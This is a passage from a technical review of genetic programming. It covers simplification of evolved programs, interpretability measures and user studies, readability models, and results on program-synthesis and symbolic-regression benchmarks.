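Each step needs its own rule, such as "zero times anything is zero", and some familiar rules are wrong for protected division. Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024), in *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, use the data instead. Their system records what every branch returns on every row and looks for branches with the same results. Suppose that the 17-node formula runs on three rows of data, in which x is 2, 5 and 1, and y is 1, 2 and 4:

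| Branch | Nodes | Row 1 | Row 2 | Row 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x + 0 \* (y + 1) | 7 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| x | 1 | 2 | 5 | 1 |
| y + (y + y) | 5 | 3 | 6 | 12 |
| 3 \* y | 3 | 3 | 6 | 12 |

The system takes the largest branch that has a smaller equivalent in the tree and replaces it with the smallest such equivalent. Here it replaces the seven-node branch with x, then y + (y + y) with 3 \* y, which gives the nine-node version. It cannot produce the seven-node version because the original tree does not contain 9 \* (y \* y).

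Branches that give the same outputs on the data may still differ on other inputs. If every x in the data were positive, the system could replace the absolute value of x with x, and the shortened model would give different outputs for negative inputs.

Banzhaf and Bakurov also tried an approximate form, which treats two branches as equal if their results are close enough. If y is always tiny, for example, x + 9 \* (y \* y) is nearly x, and the system may drop the second term.

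They tested both forms on five regression datasets, with populations of 100 programs and no depth limit. The exact form made programs two to three times shorter on average, and the approximate form made them 10 to 20 times shorter. Approximation lowered the population's average error but made the best programs worse. In one case, the coarser settings reduced the best program to a single node, which was of little use.

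The team shortened copies of programs and left the evolving population unchanged, so the search kept its inert code. *Avoiding the Bloat* cites earlier experiments in which removing inert code in every generation made GP perform significantly worse.

### Fragments that separate runs have in common

Simplification may still leave a program that is hard to follow. Wolfson and colleagues ran 50 searches for a program that finds a number in a sorted list, and 35 succeeded. The programs use versions of binary search, which checks the middle of the list, discards the half that cannot contain the number, and repeats. The team reduced one of them from 50 nodes to 14 by hand. They simplified the whole set with automatic rules, such as replacing "if true, do A, otherwise do B" with A, but the resulting programs still had between 17 and 175 nodes.

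The team then looked for fragments that several programs shared. Their system, G-PEA, gives every pair of branches a distance between 0 and 1, based on the edits that would turn one into the other. Edits that are unlikely to change what the code does add little to this distance. The system groups similar branches from different programs. A fragment that evolved independently several times probably does something necessary.

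The groups that they describe each contain fragments from six or seven of the 35 programs. In one group, all the fragments lower the upper limit of the search when the number is smaller than the current element. Here is one of them in plainer notation:

```
if number < element:
    if number < element:
        upper = position
    else:
        lower = position      (never runs)
```

Comparing this with simpler versions makes it easier to notice that the last line has no effect. Another group contained a tangled fragment of 41 nodes and an equivalent one of 20, so a person could read the shorter one.

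G-PEA does not show what a fragment is for. The fragments in one group keep the current position if it holds the number and otherwise move back to the middle. Wolfson and colleagues worked out that this handles the case where only two elements remain and rounding down would make the program miss the second. Two of these fragments were in code that never runs, so repetition alone does not prove that a fragment matters in a particular program.

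### Searching among small programs from the start

In *Less is More*, Virgolin, Medvet and colleagues (2022) argue that GP for interpretable models should look for the most accurate model within a size limit. On SRBench, a large benchmark for symbolic regression, several methods produced formulas with more than 100 components on average. In the team's experience, such formulas are too large to interpret.

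They say that a size limit is not enough, because ordinary crossover and mutation replace large blocks and work badly on small programs. In the seven-node formula (x + 1)\*x + 1, for example, a branch that starts at a random node contains 2.7 nodes on average, or 39% of the formula, compared with only 5% in a balanced tree of 127 nodes. One crossover can therefore destroy most of what earlier generations achieved in a small program.

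Their own system, GP-GOMEA, identifies patterns in the population and spreads them. It had some of the best combinations of accuracy and simplicity on SRBench. *Less is More* is a short position paper, though, and has no experiment comparing searching among small programs with shortening large ones afterwards.

A search can also test programs in order of length, shortest first. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) avoids bloat this way. But the number of programs rises quickly with length. Even with only +, x and 0, there are 80 programs with seven nodes and about 34 million with 21.

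### Minimalist GP

Trujillo (2026), in *Minimalist Genetic Programming*, goes further and replaces evolution. His method takes its main operation, MERGE, from Noam Chomsky's theory of how people build sentences. It starts with a collection of loose variables and operators, picks two pieces at random and joins them:

```
x       and  *      give   x *        (incomplete)
x *     and  x      give   x * x      (complete)
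x * x   and  +      give   x * x +    (incomplete)
x * x + and  x      give   x * x + x  (complete)
```

If the system picks two complete formulas, it keeps one, either at random or by accuracy. Each merge normally removes both pieces from the collection and puts back only the result, so the pieces run out instead of accumulating. The system repeats this many times and stores formulas with different outputs as pieces for later rounds. It then simplifies the best formula algebraically and, if some error remains, builds one or two more formulas to correct it. Trujillo also added a rule, purely for readability, that turns cos(sin(x)) into cos(x).

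He tested the method on the Nguyen problems, a standard set of short formulas. His vocabulary could express nine of the twelve, including x + x² + x³ and sin(x) + sin(y). In 30 runs on each of the nine, the method recovered the exact formula 264 times out of 270. In one of the six failures, it returned a product of more than a dozen sines and cosines, so the method can still produce a very long formula.

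The other three problems needed a logarithm, a square root or a variable exponent, which the vocabulary lacked. The method's typical errors on the training range were 8 to 68 times as large as those of an ordinary polynomial. Outside that range both did badly, but the polynomials did worse.

These results are promising but narrow. The method does not yet fit numerical constants, so Trujillo left them out of one problem. He cites earlier work to say that standard GP struggles with these formulas, but he did not run it alongside his own method.

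### When a shorter program is less accurate

In the hand-worked problem, no formula with fewer than seven nodes has an error below 2.5, so a limit of six nodes would rule out every perfect answer. In real applications the loss may be much smaller, as it was for the multi-objective appointment rules of Zhang and colleagues.

Pressure for short programs can also remove parts that a better program needs. The formula x\*x + 1 supplied the squared term for the perfect child, but it was not on the Pareto front, so a system that kept only the front would have discarded it. *EvoSpeak* (2025) warns that strong size control can eliminate useful building blocks and make the population less varied.

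Even a rule that uses size only to break ties can hinder the search. *Destructiveness of Lexicographic Parsimony Pressure and Alleviation by a Concatenation Crossover* (2018) analyses an artificial problem in which a variable counts only when the program contains several more copies of it than of its opposite. The first extra copy doesn't improve the score, so the tie-break favours the shorter program without it. Without the tie-break, copies can accumulate by chance until there are enough. A crossover that joins two whole programs reduces the problem because it can add several copies at once.

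Parsimony pressure does not always harm the search. Wolfson and colleagues left it out partly because of reports of such harm, but they also cite Kinnear's work on sorting programs, in which a size penalty made the evolved program more likely to work on every list.

A shorter program can also be more accurate on new data, because a search limited to shorter programs has fewer to choose from and so fewer opportunities to fit noise. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) derives an upper bound on the difference between the error on training data and the error on new data. One part of the bound grows with the logarithm of the number of tree structures that the maximum program size allows, and the other depends on how sensitive the predictions are to the fitted constants. An upper bound does not show which formula on a Pareto front will predict best,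 so the user has to compare the formulas on data that the search has not used.

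## Whether people can read evolved programs

Understanding a program can mean being able to calculate its output, predict how the output changes, or explain why the program works. One of the rules that Zhang and colleagues evolved for a clinic gives patient i an appointment 21 × (i − 0.3 + min(0.02i², 0.8)) minutes after the session starts. With a calculator, almost anyone can work out that patient 5 should arrive after 109 minutes. It is harder to predict whether the gaps between patients widen or narrow, and Zhang and colleagues got this partly wrong in their own description. Explaining why uneven gaps reduce waiting also requires some knowledge of clinics.

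People can have any of these abilities without the others. Few can calculate e^(0.37x) in their heads, but anyone who knows the function can say that it rises with x. The value of x³ − 3x is easy to calculate for a whole number, but most people would need a graph to see that it rises, falls and rises again. Specialists can trace every step of the solvers that Parthasarathy, Mitchell and Köstler evolved, but the team has not worked out why the solvers are fast.

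### Measures that count symbols

The simplest measure of a program's readability is its node count, which roughly reflects how much work it takes to calculate an output by hand. But it counts all symbols equally, so sin(cos(x)), with three nodes, is rated more readable than (x + 1)\*x + 1, with seven.

Halstead effort comes from software engineering. In the 1970s, Maurice Halstead proposed estimating the mental effort behind a program by counting its operators, such as + or "if", and its operands, which are variables and constants. Let n1 and n2 be the numbers of different operators and operands, and N1 and N2 the numbers of times they occur in total. Then

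```
volume      V  =  (N1 + N2) × log2(n1 + n2)
difficulty  D  =  (n1 / 2) × (N2 / n2)
effort      E  =  D × V
```

The volume is roughly the number of bits needed to write the program down. The difficulty rises with the number of different operators and with how often each operand occurs.

The function if(less(x, y), x, y), which returns the smaller of x and y, uses two operators once each, so n1 and N1 are both 2. It uses x and y twice each, so n2 is 2 and N2 is 4. The volume is 6 × log2(4) = 12, the difficulty is 1 × 2 = 2, and the effort is 24. The table compares it with three other programs:

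| Program | Nodes | Halstead effort |
|---|---|---|
| if(less(x, y), x, y) | 6 | 24 |
| if(less(x, y), if(less(x, x), y, x), y) | 11 | 77 |
| smaller_of(x, y) | 3 | 2.4 |
| g(x, y) | 3 | 2.4 |

The second program does the same thing as the first, but it contains a pointless test that more than triples its Halstead effort. This penalty for inert code makes the measure useful for judging evolved programs, and researchers have applied it to evolved models of behaviour.

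The programs in the last two rows get the same scores on both measures because they have the same number of symbols, but one is harder to read. Most people understand "smaller of" immediately, but they have to look up g and remember it. The function g is the arbitrary one from the discussion of learned blocks, which returns x + y when x is smaller than y, and x otherwise.

### A survey with right and wrong answers

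Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2020), in *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas*, used an online survey to test what people could work out about formulas. They generated 1,000 random formulas from up to four variables, simple constants, the four arithmetic operations, powers, square roots, sines and cosines. Each person received eight questions about these formulas, each with four possible answers.

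Four of the questions tested calculation, which the researchers call simulatability. In one, people had to calculate (5a + 1) / cos(b − 3.14) when a is 8 and b is 6.28. The numerator is 41 and the cosine of 3.14 is almost exactly −1, so the answer is −41. In others of the four, people had to pick the formula's graph, which arguably tests prediction as well.

The other four questions tested prediction, under the name decomposability. They were about how a formula behaves when one variable moves through an interval and the rest stay fixed, such as whether it is always defined or ever becomes negative. No question was about why a formula works. The formulas were random and didn't describe anything, so there was no reason to give.

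The team emailed university departments, posted the survey on Reddit and Twitter, and received 334 responses containing 2,672 answers in about 35 days. Respondents rated their confidence in each answer from 1 to 4. The team grouped formulas with similar structures and rescaled confidence to run from 0 to 1, then scored each group by multiplying its share of right answers by its average confidence. For example, a group with 80% right answers and an average rescaled confidence of two thirds would score 53%.

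After dropping groups with fewer than ten answers, the team had 73 groups, to which it fitted this formula:

```
score  =  79.1  −  0.2 × nodes
                −  0.5 × operations
                −  3.4 × non-arithmetic operations
                −  4.5 × compositions
```

Non-arithmetic operations include sines and cosines. A composition places one of them directly inside another, so sin(cos(x)) has one:

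| Formula | Nodes | Operations | Non-arithmetic | Compositions | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (x + 1)\*x + 1 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 76.2 |
| sin(x) + 1 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 73.9 |
| sin(cos(x)) | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 66.2 |

Ranking by node count gives the reverse order. According to the fitted score, sin(cos(x)) is about as hard as a sum of fifteen variables, which has 29 nodes.

To check the score, the team left out each group in turn and predicted it from the others. The predictions had an R² of 0.545, where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average, so four simple counts explain slightly more than half of the variation between groups. This is respectable for such a simple score, but it concerns averages and does not show whether a particular person will understand a particular formula. There were too few respondents to fit separate scores for beginners and experts. The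 score also combines calculation, prediction and confidence, so a low value could mean that people answered wrongly or that they answered correctly but felt unsure.

Virgolin and colleagues then ran GP on 13 datasets with accuracy as one goal and either the fitted score or the node count as the other. The fitted score often led to slightly longer formulas with fewer non-arithmetic functions. Among the more accurate formulas from each search, those evolved with the fitted score had significantly lower errors on new data in nine datasets, probably because a score with four components lets more kinds of formula survive and so keeps the population varied. The team also considered these formulas at least as easy to read, but only from its own inspection of examples.

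### Ratings of Java code

The readability of programs in an ordinary programming language also depends on names, layout and comments. *Reassessing Java Code Readability Models with a Human-Centered Approach* (Sergeyuk, Serova and colleagues, 2024) describes five models that predict how readable people will find a piece of Java. The earliest, by Buse and Weimer, learned from the ratings that 120 students gave 100 short pieces of code on a scale from 1 to 5. It used 25 features of the code, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.63 with the average ratings, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

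Posnett, Hindle and Devanbu did better on the same ratings with only three features: the number of lines, the Halstead volume, and a measure of how varied the symbols are. Two later models, one with 104 features and the other a neural network, correctly sort code into readable and unreadable about 85% of the time.

Sergeyuk and colleagues tested whether such models also work on code written by a language model. They used ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo to generate 120 Java programs of up to 50 lines, and interviewed 15 developers to find out which aspects of code affect readability. Then 390 programmers rated the programs. The models' scores correlated only weakly with the programmers' ratings.

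The programmers also agreed little with one another, which limits how well any single score could predict their ratings. The choice of programs may have weakened the correlation too. All were short and ran correctly, and both the models and the programmers often rated them as readable, so there may have been few clear differences to detect.

A readability model that agrees only weakly with readers is risky to use as a goal in GP. Evolution selects programs that raise the score, even when they do so by exploiting the model's mistakes, so it could favour programs that have the right line and symbol counts but still make no sense to anyone.

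### Asking the reader during the search

If readers disagree, a search could learn one person's preferences. Virgolin, De Lorenzo and colleagues (2021) built such a system in *Model Learning with Personalized Interpretability Estimation (ML-PIE)*. While GP runs, the user sees two of its formulas and clicks on the one that seems more interpretable. A small neural network learns from the clicks to score formulas, and GP optimizes both this score and accuracy.

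The network receives six facts about each formula, such as its size and the number of different variables. Suppose it scores formula A at 0.2 and formula B at 0.5, but the user picks A. The training error is the rejected formula's score minus the chosen formula's score, which is 0.3. Training reduces this error by raising A's score relative to B's. The user therefore only has to click the better formula, not rate either one with a number.

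To make good use of each click, the system shows the user formulas whose network scores are uncertain. To estimate this uncertainty, it scores each formula ten times, randomly switching off some of the network's units each time, and measures how much the scores vary. Before the user's first click, the network trains on random formulas labeled with the fitted score from the 2020 survey.

The network is a black box, but it only influences which formulas survive. The user can still read the final formula without it.

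In an experiment with 61 people and two datasets, the networks' estimates of readability differed greatly depending on which user they had learned from. The participants also tended to prefer the system's formulas to those from searches that used a fixed measure of readability.

Nadizar and colleagues later examined the system's components with simulated users who each followed a fixed definition of readability. They compared several ways of encoding a formula for the network. The simplest counts how often each function and variable occurs, and the most detailed records what is at every position in the tree. The simplest encoding generally worked best with up to 150 answers, though the differences were not statistically significant. The most detailed one could do better only when the definition was complicated and there were many answers.

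Asking about random pairs generally worked as well as asking about uncertain ones, and uncertain pairs became better only after 200 to 400 answers. Training the network beforehand helped at first, but a network without this training caught up after 20 to 25 answers. The definition of readability also affected how accurate the formulas became, so some users may need a longer search than others.

The team then asked 42 students to use the system on two datasets, one about house prices and one about the heating needs of buildings. Each search took about ten minutes. Afterwards, the students compared formulas from their own search with formulas of similar accuracy from searches that used the node count or the 2020 score. They did not know which was which. They tended to prefer the formulas that were not personalised, the opposite of the earlier result.

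Nadizar and colleagues think that the students gave too few answers, barely 50 per search compared with about 100 in the earlier study. The network often failed to predict their choices. It also had more to learn, because the new description of a house-price formula contained 24 numbers instead of six. Students who gave many answers tended to prefer the personalised formulas, but they may also have been more interested in the task, so the extra answers may not explain their preference.

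Both experiments recorded which formulas people preferred but did not measure what they understood. In a screenshot from the 2021 study, the variables are labeled x12 and x4 rather than given meaningful names, so a user could judge a formula's shape but could not explain why it predicts well. The screen also shows each formula's size, which may encourage people to choose the shorter one.

Delgado-Pérez, Ramírez and colleagues (2024), in *INTEREVO-TR*, used a similar approach for code with meaningful names. Their system evolves short programs that test Java software. It pauses now and then to show the user several tests that cover the same part of the software, and the user scores each one for readability. The user can then choose the most readable test without losing coverage of that part.

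In one example, two tests of equal length both run a method called "removeElementAt". One test calls it by name, while the other calls "clear", which runs the method indirectly, so a reader can't easily see what that test is for. A node count would not capture this difference. In an experiment with 39 participants, the results suggested that the system helps produce tests users find more readable, though this evidence also consists of opinions.

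### Following a whole population

A user who wants to guide a search has to understand many programs at once. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in LLM-driven program evolution, in which a large language model writes the altered programs. The system displays the programs as a family tree, summarises the strategies tried in the search, and has a chat assistant that explains the code.

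Twelve people, all fluent in Python and most of them graduate students, used both EvoMaestro and the web interface of ShinkaEvolve, an existing open-source system. The two tasks were planning a drone's route and assigning computing jobs to servers. Each search began with about 50 programs. Participants had 15 minutes with each interface to find promising programs, describe the main strategies and look for programs that exploited weaknesses in the scoring. They then had 10 minutes to propose changes.

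On a seven-point scale, the median rating for understanding how the population evolved was 6 with EvoMaestro and 5 with ShinkaEvolve. The medians for seeing which algorithm each program used were also 6 and 5. Both differences were statistically significant. Participants also reported a lower workload with EvoMaestro, with a median of 3.08 out of 7, compared with 4.25 for ShinkaEvolve.

But users' median rating of their own success at the tasks was the same with both systems. Marking the answers to some of the tasks could have tested success more directly, since a program either exploits a weakness in the scoring or does not. Liang and colleagues report ratings, workload and interviews, but no marks. The comparison also favoured EvoMaestro in one respect, because its users could change a running search, while ShinkaEvolve's users could only write down what they would have changed.

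The chat assistant was the highest-rated feature, with a median rating of 7. Liang and colleagues warn that its explanations may be plausible but incorrect, and that users may miss the errors, especially outside their own field. A person who relies on the assistant may understand its explanation but not the program itself.

### Explanations in plain language

*EvoSpeak* uses a language model to write reports about evolved rules for scheduling work in a factory where new jobs arrive unpredictably. A rule might, for example, choose a machine for the next operation. The rules can be large, deeply nested trees that the factory's staff cannot follow. The language model suggests rules before the search and explains the final rule afterwards, but it is not used during the search because querying it for every change would cost too much.

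A clear report does not make the rule itself readable. Rudin's objection to explanations of black boxes applies here too, because the report is a second model that may differ from the first. Suppose a rule calculates max(w − p, p) for each machine and picks the machine with the lowest value. Here w is the work already waiting there, and p is the time that the new job would take. A plausible summary would be that the rule prefers short queues and fast machines. Now consider two machines with equal queues:

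| Machine | Waiting work, w | Job time, p | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| B | 100 | 40 | 60 |

The rule picks B, although the job would take four times as long there. The summary is right about job times when queues are short, but when w is more than twice p, a longer job time lowers the value. Someone who read only the summary would predict the wrong machine.

One way to check a report is to give it to people without the rule, ask them which machine the rule will choose in many situations, and compare their answers with the rule's actual choices, which are easy to get by running it. The situations should include unusual ones, such as very long queues, where a short summary is most likely to fail. *EvoSpeak* presents its reports as a way to improve transparency and trust, but readers can find a wrong report clear and convincing, so their trust is justified only if the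 report passes a test like this.

### Do readable parts make a readable whole?

GP may produce interpretable models because people who understand the building blocks have a chance of understanding the whole program. The 2020 survey is consistent with this claim, but not with the stronger claim that understanding the blocks is enough, because how they are combined also matters. All the survey's formulas used functions from school mathematics, yet some structures were much harder than others. In the fitted score, putting a sine inside a cosine lowers the score more than using the two functions separately. A designer can write a grammar that forbids such nesting, if the loss of accuracy is acceptable.

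The survey did not compare familiar blocks with unfamiliar ones, so it does not show that familiar blocks help. The formula measures can't show this either, because they don't account for what a reader already knows. The personalised searches measured preferences, and at least the 2021 interface replaced variable names with numbers, which removed much of the meaning that familiar blocks are supposed to provide.

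Among these studies, only the 2020 survey reports whether people's answers were right, and its formulas were random. It cites an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues that measured how far people's estimates were from a linear model's output, but that model was not an evolved program either. Evolved programs could be harder to understand than random formulas because they contain more inert and roundabout code, or easier because they describe something real.

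A direct test would use evolved programs that behave identically but have different building blocks, like the two versions of the doctor's appointment rule. One group would read the version with domain functions, and another the version in bare arithmetic. A third would read a version as short as the first, but with arbitrary function names and the functions' definitions alongside. All three groups would calculate outputs, predict the effects of changes and explain why the rule works, and a specialist would mark the explanations. If the first group did better than the third, familiarity would be the reason, since their programs would be equally short.

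## What structured search has achieved

Structured search evolves programs from fixed building blocks, without a language model, and uses types, a grammar or a closed instruction set to keep every program valid. The clinic timetables, equation solvers and cell images described earlier are single applications, each with blocks that specialists prepared for it. Shared benchmarks give broader evidence because many teams try the same tasks. The main benchmarks cover programming exercises, formulas that fit data, and the control of simulated machines.

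### Programming exercises

*General Program Synthesis Benchmark Suite* (Helmuth and Spector, 2015) contains 29 exercises from an online programming textbook and a set of student assignments. In the easiest, Number IO, the program adds a whole number and a decimal. In Syllables, it counts the vowels in a piece of text. The search receives only example inputs with their correct outputs, usually 100 to 200, and not these descriptions.

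A finished program must then give the right answer on every training case and on every case in an unseen set, usually about ten times as large. This is much stricter than the usual standard for formulas, which allows a small error. Because each run starts from random programs, researchers repeat the search, often 100 times, and report the success rate, the share of runs that end with a fully correct program.

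Helmuth and Spector also set a rule for choosing the building blocks. The user decides which data types a task might need, then includes every instruction for those types. A user who supplied only the five instructions in a known solution would already have done much of the search by hand.

The first runs of PushGP, which evolves programs in the stack language Push, solved 22 of the 29 tasks at least once, with an average of 23 successes in 100 runs. *PSB2* (Helmuth and Kelly, 2021) reports that by 2021 its best results had reached 25 tasks and an average of 42 successes in 100 runs. *Recent Developments in Program Synthesis with Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sobania, Schweim and Rothlauf, 2021) reviewed 54 papers that used the suite. In these papers, Push and other stack-based systems had solved 25 tasks, and grammar-guided systems, which mostly evolve Python, had also solved 25. Only a stack-based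 system had solved String Differences, and only grammar-guided systems had solved Pig Latin, both in at most 5% of runs. Linear GP had solved seven tasks, but only five of the papers used it. Code Building GP, which connects typed functions from existing code, had also solved some tasks.

The next table gives the survey's success rates for nine of the tasks. The median covers all the results the papers reported, so it mixes old and new systems.

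| Task | What the program must do | Loop needed | Median success | Best success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number IO | add two numbers | no | 96% | 100% |
| Smallest | find the smallest of four numbers | no | 78% | 100% |
| Replace Space with Newline | replace spaces and count the other characters | yes | 51% | 100% |
| Vector Average | average a list | yes | 32.5% | 100% |
| Syllables | count vowels | yes | 12.5% | 76% |
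| Count Odds | count the odd numbers in a list | yes | 5% | 22% |
| Even Squares | list the even squares below n | yes | 0% | 15% |
| Checksum | turn a text into one check character | yes | 0% | 56% |
| Collatz Numbers | count the steps of a number sequence | yes | 0% | 0% |

In the survey, no evolutionary system had solved Collatz Numbers, Wallis Pi (an approximation of π/4) or Word Stats (statistics on the words in a file). Helmuth and Kelly mention that Collatz Numbers was solved by a hill-climbing method, which improves one program instead of a population.

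### Why some short programs are hard to find

The Smallest problem is easy because evolution can solve it in stages. If the four inputs are random and all different, a program that returns the first one is right in a quarter of cases. A program that returns the smaller of two inputs is right in half, and one that returns the smallest of three is right in three quarters. Each step raises the score, so selection keeps it.

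Checksum has no such stages. The program must add up the characters' numerical codes, take the remainder after dividing by 64, add 32, and convert the result back into a character. For the text "ProgSys", the codes add up to 727, the remainder is 23, and adding 32 gives 55, the code for "7". The fitness score depends only on that final character, so a program that stops at 23 scores no better than one that prints a random character. Sobania and colleagues doubt that even an experienced programmer could work out the rule from examples alone. They suggest giving evolution separate tests for the intermediate steps, as programmers often do.

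The choice of parents also matters. Tournament selection adds up a program's errors on all the cases, which hides what the program does well. Lexicase selection puts the cases in a random order, keeps only the programs with the lowest error on the first case, then compares the survivors on the second, and continues until one is left. Suppose that three programs have these errors:

| Program | Case 1 | Case 2 | Case 3 | Total |
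|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 5 | 15 |
| C | 9 | 0 | 1 | 10 |

Program A has the worst total, but lexicase selection picks it whenever case 1 comes first, which is a third of the time. Lexicase selection never picks Program B, which is mediocre on every case. A program that has solved one part of the problem can therefore pass that part on to its offspring. In the survey, versions of lexicase selection had the best average results for both stack-based and grammar-guided systems.

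Comparisons between systems are less reliable because the systems had different building blocks. On Mirror Image, where the program must check whether one list is the reverse of another, stack-based systems had a median success rate of nearly 100%, while grammar-guided systems usually failed. On Vector Average, the medians were around 70% for stack-based systems and below 10% for grammar-guided ones. These gaps may reflect the building blocks more than the search method. For example, Mirror Image would be simple if a grammar included Python's function for reversing a list.

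The finished programs are short but don't look like ordinary code. In Push, the smallest of a, b, c and d is "a b min c d min min", which a reader has to follow on the stack. Sobania and colleagues show how a grammar would write the same solution in Python. It looks like this with simpler names:

```
def smallest(a, b, c, d):
    n1, n2, n3 = 0, 0, 0
    t1, t2, t3 = False, False, False
    n1 = min(min(a, b), min(c, d))
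    return n1
```

The grammar declares six variables in advance, so that every later line can use them safely, but this program needs only one. The fourth line is easy to read. The survey also cites research showing that the Python such systems produce still differs greatly from code people write.

### A harder set of exercises

By 2021 some of the original tasks had become too easy to separate good systems from better ones. Helmuth and Kelly replaced them with 25 new tasks from coding websites and their own courses. They left out every task that PushGP solved in more than 60% of their trial runs, so low scores partly result from this selection.

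Each run had a budget of 60 million program executions, enough to test 1,000 programs on 200 cases for 300 generations. PushGP solved 13 of the 25 tasks, with an average of 10 successes in 100 runs. Hernandez, Saini and colleagues reran PushGP in *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (2025), using a form of lexicase selection that tests programs on a random quarter of the cases in each generation. This allowed four times as many generations for the same budget, and PushGP solved 17 tasks.

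| Task | What the program must do | Successes in 100 runs, 2021 | Successes in 100 runs, 2025 | Smallest solution, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substitution Cipher | decode a message with a given key | 60 | 77 | 9 instructions |
| Fuel Cost | divide each number by 3, round down, subtract 2, add up | 50 | 56 | 9 |
| Fizz Buzz | replace multiples of 3 and 5 with words | 25 | 82 | 19 |
| Coin Sums | make an amount with the fewest coins | 2 | 17 | 33 |
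| Camel Case | change how a text joins its words | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| Cut Vector | split a list into two nearly equal sums | 0 | 1 | none |
| Vector Distance | find the distance between two points | 0 | 0 | none |

The successes on Fuel Cost show how much selection helps. The task's instruction set has 117 instructions, so there are about 4 × 10¹⁸ possible sequences of nine. Each run in 2021 tested at most 300,000 programs, yet half of the runs found a solution. Many different sequences solve the task, but random guessing would still be very unlikely to do as well.

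The total of 17 tasks includes every task that PushGP solved at least once, so it overstates the system's reliability. In the 2025 runs, PushGP succeeded at least half the time on only five tasks. It succeeded in fewer than 20 runs on each of the other twelve, including four on which it succeeded exactly once. If the true success rate on a task is 1%, 100 runs have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, so a difference of one or two tasks between studies may be luck. A user would need about 69 runs for an even chance of solving such a task.

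Progress also seems to have slowed. Hernandez and colleagues report that Helmuth and Spector had already reached 17 tasks with the same kind of selection in 2022. The tasks are practice exercises for human programmers, and across all runs in the two studies, including some early trials, PushGP has solved 19 of the 25 at least once. The other six are scoring a bowling game, checking a card number, marking a guess in Mastermind, totalling a discounted shopping list, reversing long words, and Vector Distance.

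### Passing the training cases and failing on new ones

Some evolved programs pass every training case but fail on unseen ones. In the 2021 runs, about 42 programs passed all the training cases for the Twitter task, which checks the length of a message, but only 31 also passed the unseen cases. On Bouncing Balls, two programs passed the training cases and neither passed the unseen ones.

The problem is worst when the answer is true or false, because a wrong program can easily give the right answer. For Mirror Image, suppose a program checks only whether the first number in one list equals the last number in the other. It is right whenever one list is the reverse of the other. If the remaining cases are random pairs of lists, with numbers from −1,000 to 1,000, it is wrong on only about one pair in 2,001. It would have a 98% chance of passing 50 such pairs in training.

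The program would also have a 78% chance of passing 500 more random pairs in the test, so even a large set of unseen cases can miss the fault. Hand-picked cases are a better check. A single pair of lists that mirror each other except in the middle, such as 1, 2, 3, 4 and 4, 3, 9, 1, would expose the fault. Both suites include deliberately awkward inputs as well as random ones.

Sobania and colleagues note that lexicase selection finds the most solutions overall, but that its solutions to true-or-false tasks often generalise badly. Lexicase selection rewards success on individual cases, which makes it easier for programs to fit the peculiarities of those cases.

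Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, found that smaller Push programs tend to generalise better. They then tested whether shortening a program improves it. Their method removes a few random pieces, runs the rest on the training cases, and keeps the shorter program only if every error is unchanged. It repeats this 10,000 times, which takes about as much computation as ten generations of the search.

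The team applied five versions of the method to evolved programs for 24 tasks from the 2015 suite, with 100 attempts per program. Most programs shrank to half their size or less. The share of programs that passed the unseen cases rose or stayed the same on every task except Double Letters. It improved by as much as 25% on Median, where the program must find the middle of three numbers.

For example, suppose a program for Smallest returns 0 whenever the first input is 57 and otherwise works correctly. If no training case starts with 57, the extra rule doesn't affect the score, so evolution does not select against it. Simplification can delete the rule without changing any training result, and the program then also works when the first input is 57. Ordinary algebraic simplification could not remove the rule, because it never changes what a program does.

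The same method can also delete a rule that only rare inputs need, as in the earlier absolute-value example, so it depends on good training cases. The experiment suggests that deletion helps evolved Push programs more often than it harms them.

Simplification can also remove some strange code. Helmuth and colleagues report that Push programs often use the number of instructions still waiting to run as a numerical constant. A program might get the number 7 because seven instructions are in the queue, regardless of what they do. Two of the five versions of the method can replace such instructions with blanks that do nothing, which keeps the constant and lets a reader see that the instructions themselves don't matter.

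### Formulas that fit data

Symbolic regression has its own benchmark, SRBench. La Cava, Orzechowski and colleagues described its best-known edition in *Contemporary Symbolic Regression Methods and their Relative Performance* (2021). They ran 14 symbolic regression methods and seven other machine-learning methods on 252 problems. According to *Scaling Up Unbiased Search-based Symbolic Regression* (2025), 130 of these problems have a known formula to recover and 122 do not.

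Researchers later found several faults in this design. More than 100 of the known formulas came from the Feynman lectures on physics, and critics cited in *Current Challenges of Symbolic Regression* (2025) objected that the artificial data for these formulas did not resemble real measurements. About half of the problems without a known formula were variations on a single artificial function. *ERBench* (2026) adds that nobody could compare new methods fairly once the test data were public, presumably because developers could tune their methods to those data.

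In *Call for Action*, Imai Aldeia, Cranmer and colleagues (2025) produced a new edition of the benchmark, which Cava Lab's *SRBench* page lists as current. It has 25 methods but only 24 datasets. Twelve of the datasets have no known formula. The team chose these for variety and left out any that a straight-line model could fit almost perfectly. The other twelve contain measurements or noisy simulations of well-known scientific relationships. Each method had up to six hours to tune its settings on a dataset and one hour for each run, on a single processor core. The team repeated every run 30 times.

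On the datasets without a known formula, the team scored each method by its best R² on held-out data, where 1 is perfect. The overall score is the average of these best values, with negative values counted as 0. Three GP systems, Brush, GP-GOMEA and GPZGD, were among the highest scorers. Most of the leading methods use a separate procedure to fit the numbers in a formula, so evolution only needs to find its structure. No method was best on every dataset, and some methods with poor overall scores were the best on one dataset.

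These scores are optimistic because the team used the test data to pick the best of 30 runs. A user with a new problem would have to choose a formula without that information.

The 2025 edition also can't show whether formulas are as accurate as opaque models, since all 25 of its methods are for symbolic regression. The comparison with other machine-learning methods dates from 2021, and both kinds of method have changed since then. No newer benchmark has answered the question. *SymbolicArena* (2026), for example, reduces 664 tasks to a representative set of 50 so that comparing symbolic methods with one another takes less computation.

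### Which laws the searches recovered

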